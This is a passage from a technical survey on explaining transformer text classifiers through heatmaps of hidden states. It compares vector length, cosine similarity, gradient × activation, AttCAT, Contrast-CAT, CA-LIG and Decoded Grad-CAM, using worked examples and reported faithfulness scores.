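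SHAP separates relevant from other words more clearly than the cosine masks do, both here and in 12 of the study's 14 combinations of task, model and choice of paragraph. For BERT, the cosine masks beat LIME on the difference between the scores of relevant and other words, but doubling all of a method's scores would double this difference without improving the heatmap. Such scaling doesn't affect the ratio between the scores. Relevant words score about twice as high as the others with cosine masks, 19 times as high with SHAP and 28 times as high with LIME. If annotators had marked a tenth of the words as relevant, about 80% of the total highlighting from the cosine masks would fall on unmarked words, against about 30% for SHAP.

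The study reports no test of faithfulness. The choice of layer matters here because the head of a [CLS] classifier never receives the words' last hidden states, so any link between those states and the prediction must be indirect.

Abbasi and colleagues describe one indirect link, in which [CLS] resembles a word because it took in information from that word. But two positions can also resemble each other because both took in information from a third. In "Not a dull minute.", the final states of "minute" and [CLS] might both contain much information from "not" and "dull". A similarity heatmap would then highlight "minute", even though it supplied none of the evidence. The same mechanism could produce the connected phrases that Parola and colleagues find human-like, since neighbouring words often take in information from the same context.

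No published study seems to score raw layer outputs against human rationales without using masks or translating the outputs into words. Hou and Castanon come close, and report that later layers agree better with human judgement, but they scored translated states.

### A faithfulness test of last-layer states

Abbasi and colleagues tested the faithfulness of a closely related way of reading hidden states. They applied the classification head to the last hidden state of every token, not just that of [CLS], and used the score for the predicted class as the token's importance. Unlike plain similarity, this method uses the head's weights for the class, but it still needs no gradients or training. They also tried the length of each token's input embedding, alone and multiplied by the head's score.

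To compare rankings, they removed more and more of the top-ranked tokens and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall is better. For the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, they report:

| How the tokens were ranked | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.245 | 0.256 |
| Length of the input embedding | 0.311 | 0.299 |
| Gradient × input | 0.339 | 0.236 |
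| Integrated Gradients | 0.367 | 0.220 |
| Head applied to last hidden states | 0.364 | 0.341 |
| Length × head's score | 0.423 | 0.341 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | not applicable |

This is the strongest evidence for direct reading. In BERT, these states rank words about as well as Integrated Gradients does, even though only the state at the position that feeds the head affects the label. In Llama 2, they do clearly better than the gradient methods, which do worse than random ranking. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the success to the residual connection, which carries much of each word's identity to the last layer. The last layer also applies the same weights at every position, which probably helps because evidence for "positive" may then appear in the same features at each one.

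The method misses some of what DecompX finds. DecompX splits each hidden state into parts that come from different input tokens and follows these parts through BERT's layers, and its average fall in probability is more than 50% larger. The gap was much smaller on a second task for BERT, judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 0.566 for the head's scores and 0.585 for DecompX. So last hidden states can be a good guide to what the model used, but how good depends on the task, and a heatmap doesn't show how reliable they are in a given case.

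### Vector length

A vector's length is the simplest way to reduce its 768 numbers to one. The argument for using it is that a longer vector adds more to the weighted sums that attention computes. Abbasi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the length of a word's input embedding reflected how much information the word carries, and rare words had longer vectors than common ones.

That may explain why length beat random ranking for sentiment, since rare words are more likely to be adjectives or nouns than function words like "the" or "of". But a word's length is the same whichever class the model predicts, so it can't show which class the word supports. In Llama 2, ranking by length did no better than random ranking on two other tasks, scoring 0.420 against 0.421 on one and 0.272 against 0.284 on the other.

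All these figures concern input embeddings. A small example shows how reading hidden states directly can mislead in deeper layers. Suppose a model has only two features, the hidden states of two words are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the [CLS] state is their sum, (3, 1). The class weights are (0, 2), so the class score is 2. The first word's vector has length 3 but contributes 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 to the score, while the second has length 1 and contributes all 2. A heatmap of vector length would highlight the wrong word, as would a heatmap of cosine similarity to [CLS], which is 0.95 for the first word and 0.32 for the second.

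Real transformers add a further problem because they normalise their hidden states. Each BERT layer ends by shifting and scaling every row so that its 768 values have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives all rows the same length, the square root of 768, or about 27.7. The layer then multiplies each feature by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so any difference in length between two words reflects only how their values line up with these factors and constants. In Llama models, layer outputs can vary greatly in length, but the next layer rescales each state before computing queries, keys and values from it, so attention never receives the original length. Length still has one effect in these models, because later additions change the direction of a longer state less.

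Experiments on attention also favour direction over length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much one token adds to another position's attention output as a product of three factors:

c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v)

Here α is the attention weight, v is the token's value vector after the head's output weights have been applied, and o is the total output. The cosine is positive if the token pushes the output toward its final direction and negative if it pushes against it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from four generative models in order of importance and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Attention weights alone gave the least faithful ranking. Multiplying them by the length of v improved the ranking, and including the cosine as well gave the best ranking for every model and removal rate.

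The same pattern appears in text classifiers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared two ways of measuring what each token contributes to a layer, one based on the length of the contribution and one on its distance from the layer's output. For BERT on film-review sentences, distance did better on both metrics. Comprehensiveness (higher is better) was 0.300 with distance and 0.134 with length, and sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.045 with distance and 0.180 with length. Both experiments concern the vectors that tokens pass to one another rather than whole hidden states, so they test heatmaps of hidden-state length only indirectly. But the argument for length depends on how these vectors sum, and length alone is a poor guide to what each vector contributes to the sum.

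### The same model with different features

Colouring each word by its value for a single feature, such as feature 412, avoids combining the 768 numbers, but two models that make identical predictions for every text can produce entirely different maps.

Take an invertible matrix A, multiply every hidden state h by it, and adjust the class weights w to compensate:

h′ = A h, w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w, so w′ · h′ = w · h

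The score is the same, but in general every feature is now a mixture of the old ones. The table shows two such changes to the two-word example. The first rotates the vectors by 45 degrees, and the second divides feature 1 by ten and multiplies feature 2 by ten. Each cell lists the first word's value, then the second's.

| | Original | Rotated | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of feature 1 | 3, 0 | 2.1, −0.7 | 0.3, 0 |
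| Map of feature 2 | 0, 1 | 2.1, 0.7 | 0, 10 |
| Length | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.3, 10 |
| Similarity to [CLS] | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.03, 1.00 |
| Gradient × activation | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Length and similarity survive the rotation but not the rescaling, which reverses the order of the two words. Only gradient × activation, which multiplies each hidden value by the rate at which the class score changes with it and sums over the features, stays the same throughout. The reason is that the gradient g changes in the same way as the class weights:

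g′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ g, so g′ · h′ = g · h

This holds for any network above the layer, linear or not, as long as the same matrix applies at every position and whatever uses the states next undoes it exactly. The sum must also include all features, because the matrix changes the individual products and would also change a sum that left out the negative ones.

Gradient × activation, too, can change when the prediction doesn't. In the example, adding (0, 5) to both words' states and subtracting 20 from the score to compensate leaves the prediction the same, but the two words now get 10 and 12 instead of 0 and 2.

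The matrix is easy to undo immediately before a linear head. Between two BERT layers, undoing it usually takes an extra step that multiplies by A⁻¹, because the residual connection passes the states on unchanged and the normalisation treats each feature separately. So the argument doesn't show that training could equally well have produced any mixture of features. Some features in a transformer may well match nameable concepts, as many filters did in the image network that Bau and colleagues studied.

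The direct evidence for BERT is discouraging. *Analysis of Transformers*, Vijayakumar's survey of research on individual units in these models, describes an experiment in which researchers took single features from BERT's final layer, found the ten sentences in a dataset that activated each one most, and asked people what the sentences had in common. People found patterns, but repeating the exercise for the same features on other datasets showed that these patterns were what the researchers call an interpretability illusion. This happened partly because each dataset has its own peculiarities, and partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten for almost any feature will share something. Interpreting a feature from a handful of highlighted reviews carries the same risk.

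### Very large values

In trained transformers, a few hidden values can be far larger than the rest. Researchers call a feature an outlier dimension when it is extreme at many positions, and they call a few enormous values at particular positions massive activations. Either can dominate a heatmap of raw hidden states.

Massive activations occur with attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite earlier findings that sink tokens have unusually long hidden states but short value vectors. In their own plots of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives a large share of the attention but contributes very little to the output. In a classifier built from such a model, a heatmap of hidden-state length would probably highlight the first token of every text, whatever the label.

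The sinks may still have a function. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sinks push against the direction of the other tokens and so suppress weak, scattered contributions. They left the sinks in place during their main removal tests because deleting them distorted the comparison between measures. A token can thus matter to how the model works in general without being a reason for a particular label, and the size of its hidden state doesn't show whether it is such a reason.

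An outlier dimension also distorts similarity. If the first word's state in the example were (30, 0) instead of (3, 0), its similarity to [CLS] would rise from 0.95 to above 0.99, and the second word's would fall from 0.32 to 0.03. The class score would still be 2, because the class weight for that feature is zero. The plots in VisBERT can be distorted in the same way, since principal component analysis gives the most weight to the features that vary most.

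An obvious remedy is to standardise each feature before measuring anything, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *LLM Microscope* (2025) did this to the hidden states of language models before training classifiers on them, and the classifiers performed almost equally well either way. Standardising had preserved the information, and the classifiers could adjust their weights to the new scale. A heatmap of length or similarity has no weights to adjust, so standardising could change which words it highlights, and the model's predictions provide no reason to prefer either version.

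## The view that hidden states explain once weighted by the class score

In the two-word example, only gradient × activation stayed the same under both changes of features. It weights hidden states much as a class activation map weights feature maps. Researchers who favour it accept that much of a hidden state may be unrelated to the label, and rely on the gradient to pick out the part that is related. How well this works depends heavily on the classification head.

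### Exact shares under average pooling

The transfer from images is exact for classifiers that average the last hidden states and have a linear head, such as the one in *Classification of Home Network Problems with Transformers* (2023). With the head's constant term b_c included, the score is

y_c = b_c + Σ (1/n) w_c · h_i

Suppose the products w_c · h_i for the five tokens of "Not a dull minute." are 4, 0, 3, 1 and 2. The shares are 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is 2 plus b_c. The gradient of the score is w_c/n at every position, so gradient × activation gives these same shares, as does Grad-CAM before it sets negative values to zero.

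The same method can compare two classes. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) points out that the difference between two class scores is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Replacing w_c with the difference between the two classes' weights therefore splits the log-odds exactly among the tokens. Adding the same numbers to both sets of weights also no longer changes the heatmap, which removes a weakness of class activation maps for images.

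*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) lists sum and max pooling as other common choices. Sum pooling is averaging without the factor 1/n. Max pooling keeps the highest value of each feature, so each feature's contribution goes to one position. These contributions also add up, but a word whose value is just below the maximum gets no credit for that feature.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because context mixing can still put the evidence from "not" into the share at "dull".

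### What a [CLS] head changes

With a [CLS] head, only [CLS] has a non-zero gradient in the last layer, so gradient × activation there highlights only [CLS]. Using an earlier layer, as MMPretrain advises, solves this problem, but the tokens' shares of the class score are then no longer exact.

At least one more round of attention, feed-forward steps and normalisation separates an earlier layer from the score, and none of these is linear. Gradient × activation assumes that the score would keep changing at its current rate as the hidden state shrank to zero, which can be badly wrong. In Llama 2, for example, a normalisation step rescales the last token's final hidden state to a standard size before it reaches the head, so doubling or halving the state leaves the score practically unchanged. The rate of change in the state's own direction is therefore close to zero, and so is gradient × activation,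 even though this state determines the score.

Grad-CAM and gradient × activation also stop matching below the last layer. Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over all positions, while gradient × activation uses each position's own gradient. Suppose a feature has the value 4 at both words of a two-word text, and its gradient is 1 at the first word and 0 at the second. Gradient × activation gives the words 4 and 0, but Grad-CAM gives them 2 each. Since attention can largely ignore a position, most of the transformer methods use each position's own gradient.

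Splitting the class score exactly among the tokens takes more work with a [CLS] head. *DecompX* (2023) does it by extending its token-by-token split of the [CLS] state through both layers of the usual head. The methods below keep the simpler product of gradient and hidden state and try to improve it.

### AttCAT

In 2022, Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, adapted Grad-CAM to transformer text classifiers. For token i in layer l, they compute gradient × activation, which they call CAT, for class activation tokens:

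CAT_i^l = Σ_k h_ik^l · ∂y_c / ∂h_ik^l

AttCAT multiplies this by the token's attention weight α_i^l, averaged over the heads, and adds up the layers:

AttCAT_i = Σ_l α_i^l · CAT_i^l

The attention weight presumably measures how much other positions attend to the token, because the weights a token gives to others always add up to one. Qiang and colleagues keep negative scores, which count as evidence against the class.

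The AttCAT paper introduces the method with an equation in which the class score is a weighted sum of all the last layer's states. The equation holds for average pooling, but with BERT's [CLS] head, every weight except the one on the [CLS] state is zero. AttCAT works with BERT only because it also includes the earlier layers. For example, BERT classified the paper's sentence "i do not like this movie" as negative, and AttCAT gave "not" 0.72 and "like" −0.37. The first two layers supplied 0.33 of the score for "not", while the last two supplied 0.01.

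Qiang and colleagues attribute the fading scores to context mixing, which makes the states in deep layers more alike. This may explain the fading in the layers just below the top, but in the last layer a [CLS] head gives every word a score of zero, no matter how different the states are.

They tested AttCAT on BERT-base, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa (a retrained one). The tasks were sentiment analysis, judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), detecting questions with the same meaning (QQP), and question answering. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the top-ranked words in steps of 10% and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. These are some of the results for BERT, where higher is better:

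| Method | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.331 | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.138 | 0.143 |
| TransAtt | 0.354 | 0.415 | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| CAT | 0.352 | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 0.157 | 0.134 |
| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.528 | 0.164 | 0.139 |

TransAtt passes relevance scores backwards through the network and combines them with attention gradients. AttCAT beats it on every dataset except QQP. But CAT, which is gradient × activation without attention, scores slightly below TransAtt on all four sentiment datasets (the first four columns), so AttCAT's lead there on this measure comes from the attention weights. Qiang and colleagues also used a second measure, in which they replaced words with padding tokens and compared the logarithms of the probabilities. On that measure, CAT beat TransAtt on all four sentiment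 datasets.

The benefit of attention also varies between studies and models. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared CAT and AttCAT again with a very similar deletion test. For BERT on IMDB reviews, attention raised the score by 0.012, compared with 0.122 in the original study. For RoBERTa, it lowered the score slightly on all five datasets, for instance from 0.287 to 0.274 on Amazon reviews.

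Weighting by the class score makes the heatmap depend on the class. Han and colleagues computed heatmaps for two different classes on the same text and measured the rank correlation between them. With BERT, the correlation was 1.00 for raw attention, which highlights the same words for every class, and below 0.05 for CAT and AttCAT on the four sentiment datasets. Neither study includes a version of CAT that uses only the gradient, so there is no way to tell whether the hidden state improves the ranking or the gradient alone accounts for it.

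### Activations and gradients rated separately

In *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for a different task, explaining why a model scores two product descriptions as similar. The model, a version of BERT further trained on a catalogue, processes each description separately and averages its tokens' last-layer hidden states, leaving out [CLS], separators and padding. The similarity score C is the cosine between the two averages.

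Their method, BTI, takes the gradient of C with respect to the input embeddings of one description. It multiplies each embedding value E_ik by its gradient g_ik, drops the negative products and adds up the rest:

s_i = Σ_k max(0, E_ik · g_ik)

BTI rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then repeats the procedure for the other description. A word made up of several tokens gets the highest of their scores. BTI then pairs each word with the word in the other description whose last-layer states are most similar, and ranks the pairs by the product of that similarity and the two words' scores. For descriptions of two pairs of gloves, it matched "touchscreen-compatible" with "smartphone-friendly". With random weights instead of trained ones, it highlighted words such as "and", so the heatmaps depend on what the model has learned.

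Dropping negative products has a cost. A word with products of 5 and −5 gets a score of 5, although the two effects cancel.

Five people rated explanations for 100 pairs of fashion items on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| BTI (gradient × embedding) | 4.3 |
| BTI with gradients only | 3.9 |
| Plain gradients | 3.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.5 |
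| BTI on the last layer | 2.6 |
| Word rarity and fixed word vectors | 2.5 |
| BTI with embeddings only | 2.4 |

The gradient improves the rating more than the embeddings do. Adding the gradient to the embeddings raises the rating by 1.9 points, while adding the embeddings to the gradient raises it by 0.4. The two gradient-only methods differ by 0.3, so implementation details may explain part of the 0.4 gain. Embeddings without gradients do no better than a method that doesn't use the model's internals.

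The low rating for the last layer matters even more for heatmaps of hidden states. This model averages the last states of all the words, so each of them affects the score and zero gradients can't explain the low rating. The best explanations came from the embeddings, before any context mixing. Gradient weighting therefore didn't make the last layer's output a good explanation, even with a head that uses every word's last state.

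Only five people gave these ratings, which measure plausibility and concern similarity rather than classification. A faithfulness test could give a different split. Still, some image researchers have also moved away from multiplying gradients by hidden states. *LeGrad*, a method for image transformers, uses the gradient with respect to the attention maps directly as the explanation.

### Contrast-CAT

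Han and colleagues instead try to improve the hidden-state part of the product. They argue that hidden states contain features unrelated to the class, and that multiplying by the gradient doesn't remove them all. Their example is the review "It is very slow.", which BERT classified as negative. AttCAT failed to pick out "slow", while Contrast-CAT gave it the highest score.

Contrast-CAT subtracts a reference state from each hidden state before weighting it:

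I_i = Σ_l α_i^l Σ_k (h_ik^l − r_ik^l) · ∂y_c / ∂h_ik^l

The reference r comes from a training text to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for the class. For the negative review, one such text was "It is a whole lot of fun". As the formula compares states at the same position, "slow" is set against "whole", the fourth word of each sentence. A single comparison of this kind is fairly arbitrary, so the method uses many:

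1. Store the hidden states of 30 reference texts for each class.
2. Compute one heatmap per reference text.
3. For each heatmap, delete the top-ranked tokens one by one and record the average fall in the probability of the class.
4. Discard every heatmap whose average fall is less than one standard deviation above the mean, and average those that remain.

The subtraction addresses a real weakness of gradient × activation. In the two-word example, adding (0, 5) to both states changed the words' scores from 0 and 2 to 10 and 12 without changing the prediction. If the reference states contain the same (0, 5), subtracting them restores 0 and 2. In general, a vector d that the model adds to every state cancels:

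g · ((h + d) − (r + d)) = g · (h − r)

With average pooling and a linear head, if the text and the reference have the same length, the contrasted shares add up exactly to the difference between their class scores, and the head's constant cancels out. In a [CLS] classifier, their sum again only approximates this difference.

Han and colleagues compared Contrast-CAT with 11 other methods on BERT-base, using 2,000 random test texts from each of several datasets, or the full test set where it was smaller. Contrast-CAT produced the largest average fall in probability on every dataset. On Amazon reviews it scored 0.703, against 0.527 for AttCAT and 0.560 for TIS, which turns clusters of hidden states into masks and runs the classifier on the masked texts. On average over Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB, its score was 1.30 times that of the second-best method. Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds per text,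 and TIS took 22.7.

Most of this lead comes from step 4. The table gives averages for BERT over the same four datasets. The figures for CAT and AttCAT are averages of the separate results. The third row presumably uses a single reference text.

| Version | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|
| CAT | 0.502 |
| AttCAT | 0.526 |
| Contrast without attention, one reference | 0.456 |
| Contrast without attention, 30 references | 0.506 |
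| Contrast with attention, 30 references | 0.556 |
| The same, with step 4 | 0.696 |

Subtracting 30 references improves on CAT by only 0.004 without attention, and on AttCAT by 0.030 with attention. Discarding weak heatmaps then adds 0.140, more than four-fifths of the total lead over AttCAT. To choose which heatmaps to keep, this step deletes each one's top tokens and measures the fall in probability, which is almost exactly how the evaluation scores them. AttCAT can't make the same selection because it has no set of 30 heatmaps to choose from.

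It is reasonable to choose an explanation by testing it on the model. Contrast-CAT also did best for BERT when the researchers deleted the lowest-ranked tokens first, which step 4 doesn't directly select for. But the gain from step 4 comes from running the classifier on altered texts, as LIME does, so we can infer little from it about how informative the hidden states are. A fairer comparison would let every method choose among the same number of heatmaps.

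Another experiment provides better evidence that the hidden states matter. Han and colleagues replaced the reference texts while keeping the same gradients and attention weights:

| Reference texts | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability for the class | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| Random | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 |
| Same class as the text | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.124 |

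References from the same class ruin the heatmap, probably because subtracting them removes the evidence for the class along with everything else. If the heatmap's quality came entirely from the gradient, the choice of reference would matter much less. It is unclear whether the researchers applied step 4 to the random and same-class versions, so the gap between the first two rows may be partly due to filtering. The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain by filtering.

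Generative models show how badly uncorrected hidden states can distort a weighted heatmap. A good ranking causes a large fall when its top words go first and a small fall when its bottom words go first:

| Model and dataset | AttCAT, top first | AttCAT, bottom first | Contrast-CAT, top first | Contrast-CAT, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Amazon | 0.541 | 0.129 | 0.744 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.221 | 0.506 | 0.636 | 0.206 |
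| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.043 | 0.679 | 0.706 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2, Yelp | 0.339 | 0.463 | 0.727 | 0.170 |

On IMDB reviews, AttCAT ranked words in nearly the reverse order of their importance to GPT-2. CAT, which doesn't use attention, did the same (0.042 and 0.703), so attention isn't the cause. A large component shared by all hidden states could produce this pattern. If its product with the gradient is negative, the words with the largest gradients get the lowest scores. Subtracting references would remove such a component, but Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They report the separate effects of subtraction and filtering only for BERT.

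If features unrelated to the class distort AttCAT, they distort heatmaps of vector length or similarity to [CLS] even more. Those measures include every feature at full strength, whereas the gradient reduces the features that hardly affect the score. The finding therefore supports weighting hidden states by the class score over displaying them raw. It also means that weighting alone isn't enough, because a gradient measures how the score responds to a feature, not how much of the feature's value would be the same in every text.

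The number of layers also matters. Contrast-CAT scored 1.52 times as high with all layers as with only the second-to-last, which implies a score of about 0.46 for that layer alone. Scores levelled off after three or more layers. The best heatmaps in this family are therefore sums over much of the network and don't correspond to any single layer's output.

### CA-LIG

Gradient × activation uses the gradient at a single point, whereas Integrated Gradients averages it along a path. Mersha and Kalita's CA-LIG method (*Explainable AI*, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the hidden states of every layer.

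For a layer with hidden states x and baseline x′, they take m = 50 evenly spaced points along the straight line between the two. The relevance of token t is

R_t = Σ_j (x_tj − x′_tj) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂y_c / ∂x_tj(k)

where the derivative is taken at point k. With enough points, the relevance scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the model's class score and the score it gives when the baseline replaces the layer's states. This property, called completeness, holds at any layer, however non-linear the rest of the network is.

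CA-LIG then combines these scores with attention. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each layer's attention weights, written ∇A, and multiplies it by the normalised relevance scores. It averages the result over the heads and adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ Norm(R)) + I

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. After scaling each row, the method multiplies the matrices of all layers together. The product has one entry for every pair of tokens, describing how much one influenced the other.

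The final map no longer has the completeness property, because after normalisation and multiplication by attention gradients, the scores need not add up to a difference in the class score. Mersha and Kalita describe the conservation of relevance as approximate. Multiplying negative values across layers can also turn two pieces of evidence against a class into evidence for it, since −0.2 in one layer times −0.3 in the next gives +0.06.

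In the full method, a setting λ controls how much attention contributes. At λ = 0 the matrices contain only the relevance scores, and at λ = 1 the attention gradients multiply all of them, as in the formula above. Mersha and Kalita call λ = 1 a balanced combination and use it in every experiment. They report no results for λ = 0, which would have shown what integrating over hidden states achieves without attention.

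CA-LIG was applied to BERT for classifying film reviews and newsgroup posts, to two multilingual models for detecting hate speech in Amharic, and to an image transformer. The baselines were gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and two attention methods. The paper discusses Contrast-CAT but doesn't compare CA-LIG with it or with AttCAT.

The quantitative test on text compares the top 5% to 50% of words with human rationales for film reviews. Mersha and Kalita plot higher agreement for CA-LIG than for any baseline, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their faithfulness test covers only images, so how faithful CA-LIG is for text classifiers remains unknown. On images, CA-LIG scored 0.617 for insertion and 0.215 for deletion, compared with 0.567 and 0.237 for the best baseline, a form of relevance propagation that also uses attention gradients.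 CA-LIG also needs roughly 600 forward and backward passes for a 12-layer model, whereas AttCAT needs one of each.

Layer-by-layer methods are attractive mainly because they might show where in the network a decision forms. For "This movie was absolutely amazing", Mersha and Kalita report low relevance in the first four layers of BERT, a peak at layer 8 and the highest value at layer 12. They interpret this as a progression from grammar to meaning to decision. AttCAT's heatmap for "i do not like this movie" shows almost the reverse pattern, with large scores in the first layers and practically none in the last two.

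Each profile comes from one sentence, so the sentences may account for some of the difference, but the methods must account for some of it too. Under a [CLS] head, AttCAT's profile has to end at zero. In CA-LIG, completeness fixes the total relevance at each layer before normalisation. If the baselines at two layers lead to the same class score, the totals are equal. A rise from layer 4 to layer 12 can then reflect a change in how relevance is spread over the tokens, or in how the method scales it, even if no more evidence for the label has accumulated.

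## The view that hidden states must first be translated into words or concepts

In every layer, AttCAT and Contrast-CAT assign the score at position four to the fourth input word. Hou and Castanon argue that this is justified only for the embedding. Because of context mixing, a score at position four of layer 7 belongs to a mixture of words, and only part of it may be due to the fourth word.

One way to avoid the problem is to score only the embedding. Hou and Castanon reject this because gradients that reach the embedding have passed through the whole network, including the early layers, which hold the most information about word order according to a survey of 150 papers on BERT. The survey describes the last layers as the most specific to the task. Hou and Castanon therefore take the gradient only down to a middle or late layer and then work out which words the scores there belong to. The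 gradient no longer passes through the early layers, but they still affect the score because it also includes the hidden state they produced.

### Decoding "big dog"

In pre-training, BERT-type models guess masked words with a language-model head, which turns a last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A classifier has no use for this head. Hou and Castanon bring it back to decode the hidden states of any layer, in a method they call Decoded Grad-CAM:

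1. Run the fine-tuned classifier on the text and take the hidden states of layer l.
2. Compute gradient × activation at each position j, which gives a score a_j. (Hou and Castanon call this Grad-CAM, although it uses each position's own gradient.)
3. Pass each hidden state through the pre-trained language-model head to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Keep only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text. Write D_ij for the probability of token i at position j.
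5. Give each token the sum of all the positions' scores, weighted by these probabilities, and set negative sums to zero:

s_i = ReLU(Σ_j D_ij · a_j)

Hou and Castanon illustrate the idea with the input "big dog". After a few layers, each of the two hidden states is a mixture, which the head expresses as weights on "big" and "dog". The numbers below are invented.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
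| Gradient × activation | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of "big" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of all other tokens | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Without decoding, "big" would get 4 and "dog" 1. With decoding, "big" gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 and "dog" gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so "big" loses most of its lead. The new scores add up to 3.9 instead of 5 because the method discards the 1.1 that went to tokens outside the text, perhaps "large" or "puppy". Another setting, τ, restricts each position to its τ most probable tokens from the text. With τ = 1, "big" gets 2.0 and "dog" 0.6.

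The method's formula and its published pseudocode differ, so anyone who implements it has to choose between them. The formula adds up the positions and then sets negative totals to zero, whereas the pseudocode sets negative values to zero at each position before adding. If position 2 had a score of −3, the formula would give "dog" 0, because 1.2 − 1.8 is negative, and the pseudocode would give it 1.2, because the −1.8 would be set to zero first.

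Decoding also merges repeated words, because the method keeps one row of probabilities per distinct token. In "a good cast but not a good film", both uses of "good" would get the same score.

More fundamentally, the probabilities don't measure where a state's content came from. The head learned in pre-training to predict which word belongs at a position, so it may predict "dog" for the gap in "the ___ barked" even when that word isn't in the text. A high probability for "dog" at position 1 could therefore mean that the state contains information from the word "dog", or only that "dog" would fit there.

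In the last layer of a [CLS] classifier, only the [CLS] state has a non-zero gradient × activation score. Decoding can spread that score over the words of the text, which plain gradient × activation cannot do. Each word's share is the [CLS] score multiplied by the decoding head's probability for that word, so the ranking of the words depends only on the head and would be the same for every class with a positive score.

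### Results on RoBERTa

Hou and Castanon tested Decoded Grad-CAM on RoBERTa-base using SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News, which contains news articles on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). In their insertion and deletion tests, they replaced hidden tokens with a mask token, removed them from attention, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. Their main text describes deleting the least important tokens first, but their appendix describes deleting the most important first. Only the appendix's order fits the results, in which a lower area is better.

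| Method | SST-2, insertion | SST-2, deletion | AG News, insertion | AG News, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded Grad-CAM, best layer | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Grad-CAM at the embedding | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley values | – | – | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| LIME | – | – | 0.851 | 0.792 |
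| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The best layer was layer 7 for SST-2 and layer 6 for AG News. The Shapley method adds a text's tokens in 25 random orders and averages how much each token changes the prediction when added. Occlusion blanks out three neighbouring tokens at a time.

On SST-2, Decoded Grad-CAM clearly performs best, although Integrated Gradients was tested there on a different, larger model, RoBERTa-large. On AG News, Decoded Grad-CAM comes close to the best methods for insertion but falls far behind for deletion, where its area is 0.102 below random, compared with 0.274 for Shapley values. Hou and Castanon suspect that Shapley values and similar methods do well partly because they remove words that hold sentences together, which leaves texts unlike those the model was trained on. The main argument for Decoded Grad-CAM is then that it takes less compute, since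 it needs a single backward pass and the Shapley method needs many runs of the classifier. LIME also needs many runs, but it was given only 25 altered texts for each explanation, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it could perform.

The scores for Decoded Grad-CAM are somewhat inflated because Hou and Castanon chose the best layers using these same tests. The effect seems small on SST-2, where layer 6 also does well (0.854 for insertion and 0.617 for deletion). The choice matters more on AG News, where the other two layers in the main comparison, 8 and 9, have insertion areas of 0.867 and 0.879, behind occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Layer 7 won on SST-2, but when the appendix applies decoding to plain gradients instead of Grad-CAM, that layer does worse on AG News than the undecoded embedding (0.847 against 0.883 for insertion and 0.774 against 0.765 for deletion).

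The comparison also leaves open whether decoding helps at all. Decoded Grad-CAM uses a later layer than Grad-CAM at the embedding, and it also translates the scores. Separating these effects would require decoded and undecoded scores from the same layer, but the main and appendix tables give undecoded scores only for the embedding. Stopping at layer 7 could account for the whole gain on SST-2. If so, a reader could lay the scores over the tokens at the same positions and skip the language-model head. Hou and Castanon's central claim that deep scores need translating therefore rests more on their argument than on their experiments.

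They also report that later layers give explanations that make more sense to people. They base this on a test they call token overlap, which involved no human participants. For each class, they add up every token's scores over all the texts the model assigned to that class, give more weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia, and list the top k. They then count the tokens that two classes' lists share. The top 50 lists for "world" and "sports" shared no tokens with Decoded Grad-CAM and 20 with Shapley values, including "Thursday", "Reuters" and "apologised".

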